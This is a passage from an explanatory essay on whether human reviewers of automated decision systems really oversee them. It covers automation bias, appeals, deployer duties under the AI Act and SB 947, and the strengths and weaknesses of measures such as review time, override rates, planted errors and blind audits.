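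Spatola himself objects to how organisations create this behaviour. It is rational for an official to accept a tool's advice when the tool has often been helpful, managers reward output, and questioning the tool takes effort. He warns that oversight can then become "procedural theater". His article is a commentary, and much of its evidence comes from his own experiments rather than government offices. It gives stronger support for testing oversight in those offices than for any estimate of how often oversight there fails.

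Supervisors' power to override a system is weak evidence that they make the decisions, as Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore illustrates. SmarterArticles recounts a 2018 letter in which the company's lawyer said that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed people and said that supervisors could override it. In just over a year, the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency, out of a staff of about 2,500. To judge whether supervisors made those decisions, we would need to know how often they overrode the system and what evidence they looked at.

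### What human review can still do

A human reviewer may be bad at spotting errors in a stream of routine cases but still be useful when someone objects. The person affected often knows something that isn't in the system's data, such as why the scanner was idle. An appeal lets them give that information to someone who can act on it.

Appeals also let reviewers spend their time on disputed decisions. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. Checking every refusal for two minutes takes 2,000 minutes. If the agency reviews only appeals, and 30 of the wrongly refused people and 50 others appeal, it can spend 25 minutes on each case in the same total time. But the 20 wrongly refused people who don't appeal get no help, and they may be those who find the process hardest. Appeals also miss an error unless someone both knows about it and has a reason to report it. A patient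 whose cancer was missed doesn't know to complain, and a claimant whom an insurer has overpaid doesn't want to. SB 947 requires a contact person but doesn't give employees a right of appeal.

The law can give duties to the organisation as well as to the person who signs, as Article 26 of the AI Act and the burden of proof in SB 947 do. The deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how the software presents its advice and what happens to people who override it, so it can fix problems that a reviewer can't. Developers control other parts of the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users and says that developers and vendors must communicate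 clearly about their systems.

These duties answer Elish's objection only if they have consequences. A deployer can buy a training course, appoint an overseer and still leave that person 20 seconds per case. Regulators therefore need a way to check whether reviewers actually examine the cases.

### Telling a real review from a signature

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since most software records when someone opens and closes a file. It can rule out a real review, as with the 1.2 seconds that doctors at one insurer reportedly spent on each denial. But a long time doesn't prove anyone was checking, because a reviewer can leave the file open and do something else. A short review can also be enough when the AI is rarely wrong or its errors are easy to see.

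Override rates have a different problem. With p, a and r as in the earlier formula for accuracy (the share of advice that is right, the share of right advice accepted and the share of wrong advice rejected),

override rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × r

The first part counts correct advice that the reviewer overrides, and the second counts errors that the reviewer catches. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 10% of its advice, but so does someone who rejects one recommendation in ten at random. The override rate also falls when the AI improves, even if the reviewer is as careful as before. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by rejecting good advice.

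A more informative measure is how often wrong advice overturns a reviewer's correct first judgement, recorded on a sample of cases. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure with pathologists because it leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway. However, recording first judgements takes extra time and may itself make people more careful.

An employer can directly test whether a reviewer catches wrong advice by planting errors in some of the AI's recommendations, then correcting any the reviewer misses before they take effect. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 40 of 50, it runs from 66% to 90%. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. And because planted errors lead reviewers to expect more of them, testing for only one week a year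 overstates how well reviewers do the rest of the time.

In a blind audit, an expert decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice or the reviewer's decision. This can find errors that both the AI and the reviewer missed. But if 1% of final decisions are wrong, an audit of 200 cases has a 13% chance of including none of them. The auditor can also be wrong. If the auditor errs on 5% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the reviewer, they will disagree with about 6% of the decisions and be wrong in more than four-fifths of those disagreements. A second expert should therefore examine each disagreement before anyone counts it as an error.

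The insurance example shows how the measures can conflict. The AI is right on 90 of 100 claims, the planted errors are as hard to spot as its real ones, and the audit makes no mistakes.

| Reviewer | Overrides per 100 claims | Planted errors caught | Correct decisions per 100 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 90 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 10% | 82 |
| Quick reviewer | 5 | 30% | 91 |
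| Careful reviewer | 15 | 80% | 91 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100% | 10 |

The audit barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, because it mostly measures the quality of the AI. Planting errors in the AI's advice separates those two clearly, but gives the best score to a reviewer who rejects everything. An employer needs both measures, and should also check whether reviewers accept the AI's advice when it is right.

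When assessors miss most of the errors planted in a test, the result alone doesn't show whose fault it is. If they had two minutes per claim, the employer could give some of them ten minutes and repeat the test. If those assessors then catch most of the errors, the deadline was the problem, and the manager who set it should answer for the errors that got through.
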